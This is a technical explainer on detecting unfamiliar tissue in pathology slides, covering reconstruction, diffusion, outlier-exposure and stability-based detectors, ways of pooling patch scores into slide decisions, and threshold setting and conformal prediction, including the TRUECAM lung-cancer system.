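Ensemble and distance scores usually rely on a diagnostic classifier or a foundation model. Another approach, usually called anomaly detection, is to train a model on familiar tissue and flag whatever the model fits poorly. This often requires no diagnostic labels, so developers can use the unlabeled slides hospitals already have.

Much of this research treats healthy tissue as familiar and disease as the anomaly. A breast-metastasis classifier needs a model trained on both normal lymph nodes and metastases that still flags lymphoma. This is harder, because a model that has learned to reproduce metastases may reproduce other tumors too.

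### Compressing and rebuilding a patch

An autoencoder consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a patch into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the patch from that list. Developers train both on familiar patches to make the rebuilt patch as close as possible to the original. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the networks have to rely on patterns that recur in the training tissue. Tissue without those patterns should be rebuilt badly. The novelty score is the average squared error over all *n* pixel values, where *x* is the original patch and *x̂* is the rebuilt one:

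$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and blur alone gives every rebuilt patch a mean squared error of 64. If the decoder rebuilds a patch with a new stain in the training colors and is off by 10 at every pixel, the error rises by 10², or 100. If the decoder is off by 30 only inside an unseen tumor that fills 5% of the patch, the error rises by 0.05 × 30², or 45.

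| Patch | Error |
|---|---|
| Familiar tissue, familiar stain | 64 |
| Familiar tissue, new stain | 164 |
| Small unseen tumor, rebuilt badly | 109 |
| Small unseen tumor, rebuilt well | 64 |

The new stain scores highest because it affects every pixel. If all the layers are linear, the error is the squared length of a residual like ViM's, but measured on pixels. Variety among the training laboratories therefore matters here for the same reason as it does for ViM.

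The last row shows the opposite failure. All tissue contains nuclei, fibers and edges, and a decoder that can reconstruct dark nuclei in any position can probably reconstruct a lymphoma. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that compressing too much blurs normal tissue, but compressing less can let the network reconstruct anomalies as well.

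In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024), a plain autoencoder trained on common findings in stomach and colon biopsies detected slides with rarer diseases with an AUROC of only 0.64 for stomach and 0.66 for colon. On slides from another hospital, the figures were 0.55 and 0.56, close to chance. Dippel and colleagues point out that normal tissue varies far more than the manufactured parts on which engineers often test such methods.

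Comparing pixels is also a crude way to judge a rebuilt patch. A nucleus drawn slightly to one side produces errors at both its original and its new position. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström (2021), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in digital pathology using GANs*, argue that pathology needs both a better image generator and a suitable error measure. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Some detectors also compare features that another network extracts from the original and rebuilt patches. These features depend less on exact pixel positions.

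### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Some models estimate an image's likelihood, which is how probable the image is under the distribution they have learned. One is the variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one. Unseen images should get a low likelihood, but Raya (2020), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, found that variational autoencoders often gave them a higher likelihood than familiar images. Ensembles of these models helped on simple image collections but not on pathology images.

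This can happen because the most likely image may not look like a typical one. If 512 independent numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most likely combination is all zeros, yet nearly every random sample lies about 22.6 (the square root of 512) away from it. Similarly, a bland patch could have a very high likelihood without looking like any training patch. Raya therefore tested whether the likelihood and other statistics were typical of the training images, instead of only checking for a low likelihood. With a model trained on healthy tissue, this approach detected tumor with an AUROC of 0.84.

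An experiment with artificial patterns shows that such models can be misleading. Cui and colleagues drew circles on patches of normal tissue, densely on some and sparsely on others. When they trained 23 detectors on the dense patches, the average AUROC for detecting sparse ones was 0.79. When they trained on the sparse patches and tested on the dense ones, it fell to 0.55.

FastFlow, a novelty detector, computes likelihoods with a reversible network. Its AUROC was 1.00 when dense patches were the familiar class and at most 0.03 when sparse patches were. It ranked sparse patches as more novel than dense ones in both cases, even when it had been trained on sparse ones.

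### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model corrupts a patch with random noise instead of compressing it:

1. During training, developers add noise to familiar patches at many different strengths and train a network to predict the noise.
2. To score a new patch, the software adds noise up to an intermediate level.
3. The network removes the noise in small steps, filling in missing detail with patterns it has learned.
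4. The software compares the result with the original patch.

If *x*₀ is the original patch and *ε* is random noise, the corrupted patch at step *t* is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where *ᾱ* falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as the noise increases. The ratio of signal to noise is *ᾱ*/(1 − *ᾱ*), which is 9 when *ᾱ* is 0.9 and only 0.11 when *ᾱ* is 0.1. With little noise, a tumor remains visible and the network can restore it. With a lot of noise, the network may replace the tumor with familiar tissue, but it may also rearrange normal tissue and raise the error there.

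*Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Linmans, Raya and colleagues, 2024) applied one such method, AnoDDPM, to the complete CAMELYON16 test set. AnoDDPM reached AUROCs of up to 0.941 and 0.869 on two patch-level tasks and outperformed the other unsupervised methods, but fully supervised learning was still significantly better. The diffusion models replaced anomalies with more benign-looking tissue, as intended.

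These results are much better than the plain autoencoder's, though on different tissue. They also address an easier problem than detecting tissue that is new to a metastasis classifier. The anomalies in CAMELYON16 are breast metastases, which such a classifier has already been trained on. Adding metastases to the diffusion model's training images could make it better at restoring a lymphoma, and so less likely to flag it.

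A new stain may or may not increase a diffusion model's reconstruction error. Random noise largely cancels out over tens of thousands of pixels, so the average color of a patch stays visible even when fine detail is gone. A model trained on slides from many laboratories could learn to preserve that color, while a model trained on slides from only one might shift it toward the familiar stain, causing an error across the whole patch. A test on CAMELYON16 alone can't establish how a model would behave on slides from a new laboratory.

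*DiffusionQC* (Wang, Wojcik and Kang, 2026) uses a diffusion model to find artifacts from slide preparation and scanning. Sensitivity to appearance is more useful for this task than for recognizing new diseases, because the aim is to exclude bad areas of a slide.

### Rebuilding representations instead of pixels

Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025), in *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, rebuild the representation of each patch instead of its pixels. A pretrained network first converts the patch into a representation *h*. A small autoencoder compresses that to a code *c* of 128 numbers and rebuilds it as *ĥ*. An attention-based classifier uses the same codes to predict the slide's label, and one loss function trains everything together:

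$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + 0.3\sum_p \lVert h_p - \hat h_p\rVert^2 + 0.3\sum_p \lVert c_p\rVert^2$$

The second term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the third keeps the codes small. A slide's novelty score is the average reconstruction error of its patches. The researchers also built a variational version, which uses likelihood as its score.

Their lymphoma test matches the problem of the breast-metastasis classifier. The familiar slides showed CAMELYON16 lymph nodes with and without metastases, and the unseen ones showed 26 nodes with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, an aggressive cancer. They cite studies that found lymphoma in 1.6% of sentinel-node biopsies for breast cancer, more often than the few published case reports might suggest. In another test, the familiar slides were prostate biopsies from the PANDA collection, and the unseen ones were 27 prostate slides with artifacts.

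The table gives AUROCs with representations from UNI, a pathology foundation model.

| Detector | Lymphoma | Prostate artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, rebuilding error | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Variational autoencoder, likelihood | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Standard attention-based classifier, entropy | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| TransMIL, a transformer classifier, entropy | 0.877 | 0.698 |

Both autoencoders outperformed the classifiers' entropy scores, with only a small loss of classification accuracy in most settings. But the researchers ran each model only three times, and the autoencoder's lead over the standard classifier on lymphoma was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). They also didn't compare the autoencoder with a distance score on the same UNI representations, so much of the improvement may come from UNI.

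A larger problem is that the familiar and unseen slides came from different collections. Averaging over patches worked much better for lymphoma than taking the single worst patch, which gave the autoencoder an AUROC of 0.848. The advantage of averaging makes sense if the lymphoma filled most of each node, but a different stain would also raise the error on many patches.

The artifact result raises the same doubt. Artifacts covered at most 17.5% of any slide, yet the average score over all patches separated the two collections almost perfectly. Severe artifacts might explain this, but so might another difference between the collections. Scoring ordinary nodes and clean prostate biopsies from the same sources as the unseen slides would help distinguish the two explanations.

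### Twenty-three detectors on three tissues

Cui and colleagues also tested their 23 detectors on real tissue, training each one only on normal images. The anomalies were Crohn's disease in human colon, diseased glomeruli (the kidney's filtering units) in mice, and breast cancer metastases in CAMELYON16.

Most of the detectors belong to three families. Reconstruction methods rebuild the image or its features. Feature-distribution methods include variants of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance. Distillation methods train a student network to copy a teacher network on normal tissue, then flag images on which the two differ.

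Feature-distribution methods averaged an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.600 for distillation and 0.564 for reconstruction, when training was stopped at the best point for each detector. But choosing that point required examples of the anomalies, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown disease.

The results in the next table instead use a stopping rule that needs only normal images. Each value is the average across the detectors that Cui and colleagues assign to that family and, for colon and kidney, also across two patch sizes. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level is the share of abnormal images in the test set.

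| Family | Colon | Mouse kidney | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Distillation | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Reconstruction | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Feature-distribution methods performed best on all three tissues, with the largest lead on lymph nodes. The results for distillation methods are less certain because two of the four have identical results throughout the table, which looks like a copying error.

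The performance of some detectors depended heavily on the stopping point. ReContrast, a distillation method, scored 0.873 on lymph nodes when the researchers used tumor patches to help choose the stopping point, but only 0.143 when they used the rule based on normal images. Developers could therefore pick a useless version without noticing.

Crohn's disease was easier to detect with large patches than with small ones (average AUROC 0.767 versus 0.640), probably because the disease changes the arrangement of glands as well as individual cells.

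The same methods did much better on industrial defects, averaging an AUROC of 0.888 on images of hazelnuts and tiles. Cui and colleagues used default settings throughout and tested no diffusion model, so their weak reconstruction results don't contradict those for AnoDDPM. Earlier in 2025, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared reconstruction with foundation-model features on slides from other hospitals.

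### Training with slides of other organs

Dippel and colleagues had far more success with *outlier exposure*, which trains an ordinary classifier to separate familiar tissue from stand-ins for unfamiliar tissue. Their familiar slides, 961 from the stomach and 1,012 from the colon, came from routine biopsies at the Charité hospital in Berlin and showed common findings such as chronic gastritis, benign polyps and normal tissue. The stand-ins were 2,901 slides of other organs from the same hospital, plus normal colon tissue for the stomach model and normal stomach tissue for the colon model.

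The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish familiar patches from stand-in patches, and used its predicted probability that a patch was a stand-in as the novelty score. Each slide's score was the average over its highest-scoring 10% of patches. Because muscle and connective tissue occur in many organs, the researchers removed stand-in patches that closely resembled familiar ones.

They tested the models on 100 stomach slides and 100 colon slides with less common diseases, none of which they had used in training. The stomach slides included lymphomas, neuroendocrine tumors, a sarcoma and metastases from breast cancer and melanoma. The colon slides included ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease and worm infections. The AUROC was 0.950 for stomach and 0.910 for colon, and cancers were the easiest group to detect. But nine of the 19 types of stomach cancer had only one slide each, so the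 results for those types are anecdotal.

Outlier exposure was only slightly better than a nearest-neighbor score on representations from CTransPath, a network pretrained on pathology slides without diagnostic labels. This simpler method reached about 0.950 for stomach and 0.898 for colon.

The choice of stand-ins made a large difference.

| Stand-ins for unseen tissue | AUROC, colon | AUROC, stomach |
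|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.522 | 0.752 |
| Cancers of other organs, from the multi-hospital TCGA collection | 0.827 | 0.888 |
| Other organs, from the Charité | 0.885 | 0.935 |
| Other organs plus normal stomach or colon, from the Charité | 0.915 | 0.944 |

Photographs look so different from tissue that the network can tell them apart without learning much about either. TCGA slides look more like the familiar tissue, but other laboratories prepared them, so the network can partly rely on differences in staining or resolution. A detector that learns to recognize the laboratory would probably flag familiar tissue from a new hospital. Stand-ins from the same hospital reduce that risk. The TCGA slides were also less varied and mostly cancerous, which may explain part of the difference.

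In *Learning image representations for anomaly detection*, Zingman, Stierstorfer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify healthy animal tissues, including tissues from organs other than the liver. They then fitted a detector to the network's representations of normal liver. They also mixed the colors of training images to make the network less sensitive to stain. Their detector found liver changes caused by drugs.

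### Berlin's detector in Munich

Dippel and colleagues tested their models, without retraining them, on 192 stomach slides and 157 colon slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner. The AUROC for stomach was almost unchanged at 0.945, and the AUROC for colon was 0.859.

Their color changes probably helped. They adjusted every patch to the average stain of the Berlin slides, trained on randomly recolored patches, and averaged the scores of ten altered copies of each test patch. Averaging over the ten copies raised the stomach AUROC in Munich from 0.876 to 0.931 in one comparison, but made almost no difference at the home hospital in Berlin, so a test there alone would have missed the benefit.

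The Munich test was somewhat easier than routine use. The researchers left out slides with obvious tears of a kind they hadn't seen in Berlin, and matched the severity of colon inflammation to the Berlin cases. More importantly, both the familiar and the unusual slides came from Munich. If the new scanner had raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would have been unchanged, but a threshold from Berlin would have flagged more familiar tissue. The result shows that the models could still rank Munich's slides well, but not that Berlin's threshold would work there.

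Thresholds were already a problem in Berlin, where one low enough to catch every unusual slide let the software clear 36% of the common stomach cases but only 4% of the colon cases. The colon figure rose to 22% when the researchers excluded two conditions that the model missed, a harmless brown discoloration and an infection that pathologists usually need special stains to see.

In *AI in medicine*, a statement from LMU Munich, co-author Frederick Klauschen suggests that AI could diagnose about a quarter to a third of cases automatically. That estimate is optimistic for colon, where the figure was below a quarter even after those exclusions. It also relies on thresholds that fit these rare diseases, and another rare disease could score lower than any of them.

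### Perturbing the image

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *StaDis*, score novelty by stability. Their software makes a slightly altered copy of an image, runs both through the same network and measures the gap between the two representations. If *f* is the network and *x′* is the altered copy, the basic idea is

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert$$

The method assumes that the alteration shifts representations of familiar tissue less than those of unfamiliar tissue. If it moves a familiar metastasis by 0.2 in feature space and a lymphoma by 0.6, the lymphoma gets the higher novelty score. This is true even if both started close to the training images, where a score based on distance might miss the lymphoma.

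Zhang and colleagues tested StaDis on anomalous tissue, rare cases and frozen sections. It ranked first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in 10 more. For anomalous tissue patches, it improved AUROC by 7.91% with CONCH as the network.

The frozen-section test differs from the other two because freezing tissue for examination during surgery changes its appearance but not the disease. Flagging frozen sections may be useful if a classifier has never seen them, but it also means that the score responds to tissue preparation. It is therefore important to test whether StaDis also flags ordinary H&E slides from a new laboratory, especially with networks whose representations are sensitive to stain.

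### Data, computation and localization

These methods differ considerably in what they need and how precisely they can locate an anomaly.

| Method | Training data | Computation | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel autoencoder | Familiar patches, no diagnostic labels | One pass per patch | Pixel |
| Diffusion model | Familiar patches, no diagnostic labels | Many denoising passes per patch | Pixel |
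| Autoencoder on representations | Familiar slides with slide labels | One pass through a pretrained network and a small autoencoder | Patch |
| Outlier exposure | Familiar slides plus slides of other organs | One pass per altered copy of a patch | Patch |
| StaDis | None beyond the existing network's | Two passes per patch | Patch |

Diffusion usually takes the most computation to run. With about 35,000 patches per square centimeter of tissue and 50 denoising steps per patch, each square centimeter would take 1.75 million passes. Linmans and colleagues needed faster sampling techniques to process whole slides. Outlier exposure takes fairly little computation to train, and each of Dippel and colleagues' models took less than a day on one A100 graphics processor. Their results improved little beyond about 100 slides of common findings, though they still needed images to stand in for unseen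 tissue. Every method, including StaDis, needs familiar slides to set a threshold.

Showing where tissue looks unfamiliar can help a pathologist judge an alarm. Dippel and colleagues combined overlapping patches into smooth heatmaps, but these often left artifacts unmarked or only partly marked. A small bright area on the map suggests a lesion or an artifact, and a pathologist can look at the tissue to see which. A uniformly high score is harder to interpret because it could come from a new stain or from a lymphoma that has replaced the whole node.

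## Turning patch scores into a decision about a slide

Most of the novelty scores described so far apply to patches, but a pathologist has to decide whether to rely on the classifier's label for the whole slide. Software pools thousands of patch scores into a slide score, then compares it with a threshold. Either step can cause the software to miss a lesion, even when the patch detector is good.

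### Dilution and outliers

Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches. Familiar tissue scores 0.10 per patch, and a small unseen lesion covers 50 patches that score 0.90 each. The slide's mean is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.90 + 9{,}950 \times 0.10}{10{,}000} = 0.104$$

The lesion raises the mean only from 0.10 to 0.104. Familiar slides would normally differ by much more than that, so a threshold on the mean would miss the lesion. The table compares this slide with four others under five pooling rules.

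| Slide | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top 1% | Share above 0.5 | Largest connected region above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue only | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% | None |
| Unseen lesion, 50 patches at 0.90 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 50 patches |
| One blurred patch at 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.01% | 1 patch |
| Long fold, 60 patches at 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.6% | 60 patches |
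| Unfamiliar throughout, every patch at 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% | None |

The maximum patch score detects the lesion, but one blurred patch scores even higher. The maximum also depends on how much tissue the slide holds. If one familiar patch in 10,000 scores above 0.90 by chance, and patches are independent, a slide with *n* patches has at least one such patch with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This probability is 5% for a biopsy with 500 patches and 63% for a slide with 10,000.

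Averaging the highest-scoring patches limits the influence of any single patch, but the slide's score depends on how many are included. The lesion slide scores 0.50 when the top 1% of patches are averaged, but would score only 0.14 with the top 10%, the cutoff used in Dippel and colleagues' stomach and colon detectors.

The share of patches above a cutoff works well for changes that spread through the tissue. Graf and colleagues measured the share of liver area occupied by each type of lesion, and found that vacuoles inside the cells increased with the drug dose. This measure gives little weight to apoptosis, which affects single cells that are often smaller than normal liver cells. Some patches on familiar slides also score above the cutoff. If the cutoff is set so that 99.6% of familiar patches fall below it, as Graf and colleagues did for pixels, it would flag about 40 of the 10,000 patches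 on a familiar slide, nearly as many as the lesion contains.

Measuring the largest connected region helps distinguish a lesion from forty false alarms scattered over a slide, because the patches of a lesion usually touch one another and scattered false alarms rarely do. But no rule in the table separates the lesion from the long fold, so a separate artifact detector or a person has to do that.

A slide that is unfamiliar throughout, such as a lymph node replaced by lymphoma, may have no patch with an extreme score. The mean score is best for detecting such a slide, because averaging cancels random differences between patches but preserves a small rise across all of them. To catch both kinds of slide, a developer could flag any slide whose mean or largest region exceeds its threshold. Both rules cause false alarms, so allowing each a false alarm rate of 2.5% would keep the total at or below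 5%.

### Connected regions and missed metastases

*Benefits of spatial uncertainty aggregation for segmentation in digital pathology* (2024) compares searching for missed breast metastases by region and by single pixel. The researchers trained five networks to outline metastases in CAMELYON slides and counted a pixel as tumor if the networks' average tumor probability for it was above 0.95. They then grouped neighboring pixels with lower probabilities, for example from 0.55 to 0.95, and averaged the ensemble's entropy over each group. If the average exceeded a threshold fixed on validation slides, they relabeled the whole group as tumor. The baseline method relabeled pixels one at a time.

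On the CAMELYON test slides, 95–98% of the pixels relabeled by region were really tumor (the range of medians across settings), compared with about 80% of those relabeled individually. On slides from a different source, the figures were 82–94% and about 40%. Relabeling pixels individually also made the outlines less accurate overall. The study's main F-scores show a similar gap, 0.92 against 0.81 on CAMELYON, but the study calculated them from regions for one method and from pixels for the other.

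This is good evidence for pooling by region, but not for detecting unseen tissue. Every candidate region had a tumor probability of at least 0.55, so a lymphoma that the ensemble confidently classified as normal would never become a candidate. A novelty detector would have to group patches by their novelty scores instead.

### One representation for the whole slide

Multiple-instance learning offers another route, since it already combines the patches into one slide representation that a detector can score directly. Dilution still applies. If the lesion's patches receive a total attention weight *A*, the pooled representation is

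$$h = (1-A)\,h_{\text{familiar}} + A\,h_{\text{lesion}}$$

and it moves a fraction *A* of the way from the familiar tissue to the lesion. With equal weights, 50 patches in 10,000 give an *A* of 0.005. Attention could make that larger or smaller.

Le Bescond, Vakalopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning*, adapted six existing detectors to this setting. In one test, they trained a network on "bags" of about ten lymph-node patches, with or without metastasis. Nearest-neighbor distance between pooled representations detected unseen bags with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. The highest softmax probability scored only 0.16 to 0.37, so the network was usually more confident about unseen bags than about lymph-node bags.

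The unseen bags, however, contained photographs of scenes, house numbers and textures, not tissue. Every patch in them was unseen, so the test couldn't measure how well a score detects a few unseen patches among many familiar ones. With a network trained on handwritten digits, nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of only 0.62 on pictures of clothing, where another detector reached 0.99. Le Bescond and colleagues suggest choosing a score based on how developers produce the patch representations. The lymph-node network used a fixed, pretrained image model, while the digit network learned its representations along with the task.

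Detection was less accurate in tests with real tumors. Abolfath Beygi Dezfouli (2024), in *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, gave a lung-cancer classifier several attention branches and trained them to differ. The classifier detected lower-grade gliomas, a group of brain tumors, as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.849 and an FPR95 of 38%, compared with 0.830 and 49% for a standard attention-based classifier. In the benchmark by Kahya and colleagues, at the threshold that kept 95% of lung cancers, Mahalanobis distance on whole-slide representations still accepted 31–51% of the H&E slides of other cancers, depending on the collection.

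AttriMIL, the method in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024), gives every patch a positive or negative score for each class and adds up each class's scores over the slide. If every total is below zero, the software labels the slide unseen. The paper tests this rule on colorectal polyps, with four types of adenoma as familiar classes and normal tissue and hyperplastic polyps as unseen ones. Zero is a natural threshold, but using it doesn't set the false alarm rate in advance. The rule would also accept a lymph node slide containing both a familiar carcinoma and an unseen lymphoma if the carcinoma made one total positive.

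### Setting the threshold

Developers normally set the threshold on familiar slides held back from training. Training slides are unsuitable because the network has fitted them and may give them unusually low scores. The held-back slides should come from patients who are not in the training set, and the software must pool their patch scores exactly as it will in use.

A developer who wants to accept about 95% of familiar slides would set the threshold at the 96th-lowest score among 100 held-back slides. The true false-alarm rate would average about 5%, but it would vary from one set of 100 slides to another with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A threshold set at one hospital may also fail at another.

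In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier studies for choosing thresholds by hand after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the validation data. They set theirs entirely within the 941 slides used to train their lung-cancer classifier:

1. The network reads each tile (another word for a patch) 30 times with dropout. The average is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.
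2. They split the training slides into five parts and use each in turn to find the uncertainty cutoff that best separates wrong predictions from correct ones. They choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.
3. The software discards tiles above the tile cutoff and averages the predictions and uncertainties of the rest.
4. A second cutoff, found in the same way, separates confident slides from uncertain ones.

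The fixed cutoffs were then applied to two outside collections. On CPTAC, accuracy per patient was 85.3% for an ordinary classifier and 97.5% for the confident predictions. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, it was 94.1% and 100%. The system withheld about a quarter of its predictions to reach the higher accuracies.

The test on other cancers was less reassuring.

| Slides from outside the lung | Number | Confident lung-cancer label |
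|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinomas | 700 | 66.0% |
| Adenocarcinomas | 2,456 | 59.4% |
| Other tumors, with no correct label | 4,015 | 21.5% |

The confident labels in the first two rows were nearly always the right cell type. In the third row, every confident label was wrong. The system withheld more answers where no label fitted, as it should, but still gave 862 slides a confident wrong diagnosis. If the labels mean lung cancer specifically, 2,782 of the 7,171 slides (39%) received a confident wrong diagnosis.

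The system was far better at flagging images that fall between its two classes as uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues generated artificial images halfway between adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma and assembled them into slides. The system made high-confidence predictions for fewer than 1% of these slides. This supports the earlier point that uncertainty is highest between the classes a model was trained on and can be low for images outside them.

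Their pooling rule discards uncertain patches before scoring the slide. This helps the diagnosis because the classifier learned only from tumor regions and is often uncertain about ordinary lung tissue in a new slide. But if an unseen lesion produces uncertain patches, the rule discards those too. In the invented example, a patch cutoff of 0.5 would remove all 50 lesion patches and leave a slide score of 0.10, the same as for a slide with no lesion.

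### Conformal prediction

The Youden index balances two kinds of error but promises no particular error rate. Conformal prediction does make such a promise, by returning a set of possible labels instead of always choosing one. It needs a calibration set of *R* labeled slides that the network hasn't trained on, and an acceptable error rate *α*:

1. For each calibration slide, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
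2. Sort these values and take the one at position (*R* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new slide, include every label whose value of 1 minus its probability is at most *q*.

With 19 calibration slides and an *α* of 0.10, *q* is the 18th-lowest value. Suppose it is 0.62. A slide with probabilities of 0.70 for adenocarcinoma and 0.30 for squamous cell carcinoma gets only the first label, because 1 − 0.70 is below 0.62 and 1 − 0.30 is above it. A slide with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, so the software has in effect abstained.

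The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − *α* if the new slide is exchangeable with the calibration slides, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely. The value for the new slide's correct label is then equally likely to fall at any of the 20 ranks, and the set includes that label at 18 of them. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although the software will then abstain more often.

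*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) applies conformal prediction to prostate biopsies. The system made 14 errors (2%) in diagnosing cancer without the method, and one error in 794 predictions with it.

The promised error rate is an average over all slides, including those on which the software abstains. If it abstains on 40 of 100 slides and makes 5 errors on the rest, it meets a 5% target, but 8.3% of its definite answers are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each diagnosis separately. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that changing how common each label is can break the guarantee, even with images from the same source. It recommends a new calibration set for each setting. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a weighted version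 that can work without new labels, as long as the mix of images changes but the relation between image and diagnosis does not.

Neither remedy helps when the correct diagnosis is not one of the model's labels. A prediction set drawn from the labels "adenocarcinoma" and "squamous cell carcinoma" can't contain "lymphoma". If a share *π* of slides shows unseen tissue, the set contains the correct label for only about (1 − *π*)(1 − *α*) of all slides. Conformal prediction therefore needs a novelty detector to screen slides first.

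### TRUECAM

TRUECAM, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, combines the two. The preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed results. The task is again to separate lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. The main version is an Inception-v3 image network with the distance-aware SNGP layers described earlier, trained on TCGA slides.

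The first step removes uninformative tiles. Zhang and colleagues grouped the training tiles into three clusters by their representations. One came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides and another mostly from squamous slides, while the third was a mixture. They removed this mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the training tiles, and trained the network again. On a new slide, the software ignores tiles that fall in the same cluster. For foundation models, it instead drops the 60% of tiles with the highest ambiguity,

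$$a = 1 - |p_{\text{adenocarcinoma}} - p_{\text{squamous}}|$$

so a tile with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 scores 0.84, and one with 0.98 and 0.02 scores 0.04. A pathologist examined tiles from two slides and found that the ambiguous ones showed inflamed lung, connective tissue, dead tissue or artifacts. Removing the mixed cluster raised accuracy per patient by 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on CPTAC. Removing as many tiles at random made the network worse.

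The second step looks for unseen tumors. The unseen cases were 631 TCGA patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus or eye. Bladder cancers made up about two-thirds of them, because aggressive ones can closely resemble lung cancer.

| Network | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v3 | Highest probability | 0.876 |
| Inception-v3 with dropout | Highest probability | 0.884 |
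| Inception-v3 with SNGP | Highest probability | 0.898 |
| The same, with tile removal | Highest probability | 0.949 |
| UNI with TRUECAM | SNGP uncertainty | 0.967 |
| CONCH with TRUECAM | SNGP uncertainty | 0.984 |

Removing tiles improved detection more than SNGP did. The best score depended on the model, and with CONCH the probability-based score reached only 0.750. Zhang and colleagues think foundation models have better-organized representations, which makes distance from the training data more informative.

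TRUECAM's pooling rule averages the 200 tiles with the *lowest* novelty scores, the reverse of averaging the worst patches, so it flags a slide only if even the most familiar tiles look strange. ZIO's patch version likewise pools the ten patches most similar to a known diagnosis. This is a sensible way to find a slide with no lung cancer, and it is robust to folds and blur. But it would miss a small unseen lesion on a slide with plenty of ordinary lung cancer. In the invented table, the rule gives 0.10 to the first four slides and 0.30 to the last.

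The third step is conformal prediction. With a 5% target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 of 89 TCGA test patients and made fewer than four errors, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. A 1% target led to many more abstentions. At that target, Zhang and colleagues report that SNGP without tile removal gave about six more patients a single correct answer than dropout did, an increase of 23.4%. This implies that SNGP gave a single correct answer for roughly 32 of the 89 patients, so it must have abstained on more than half. The same calculation gives about 66 of 316 patients on CPTAC.

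With 100 calibration patients and a 1% target, *q* is the highest of the 100 values, so one unusual patient can determine it. The CPTAC results also relied on 100 labeled CPTAC patients for calibration, so they show that local data can restore the guarantee, not that it carries over from TCGA.

When Zhang and colleagues mixed unseen and familiar patients in equal numbers and switched novelty detection off, the correct label was in the set for only 47.8% of patients, close to the 47.5% predicted by the formula above. Detecting nearly all the unseen patients brought the figure back close to 95%, but detecting 99% of them also flagged 39% of the familiar patients.

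To avoid such a strict threshold, they added conformal risk control, which enlarges the prediction sets to allow for unseen cases that the detector misses. Coverage then stayed near 95% over a wide range of mixtures. Both lung labels are wrong for a bladder cancer, so "coverage" presumably counts an abstention as a success. The method also has to be calibrated on a mixture that includes unseen cases, and a future tumor may be harder to detect than those.

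The published evaluation is broader than the preprint's. Vanderbilt Health lists tests on slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and on breast, brain and kidney cancers. PolyU (2026) also mentions a classifier with 46 cancer classes. Neither announcement gives numerical results for these tests.

### What happens to a flagged slide

A flagged slide goes to a pathologist without an automatic diagnosis, and the pathologist's next step depends on the reason for the flag. If a conformal set contains both lung adenocarcinoma and lung squamous cell carcinoma, guidelines recommend staining for two proteins, p40 and TTF1, to tell them apart. A novelty flag doesn't narrow the diagnosis, so the pathologist may need a wider set of stains or a second opinion. Region-based pooling helps here because it shows where on the slide to look, which a distance between whole-slide representations doesn't.

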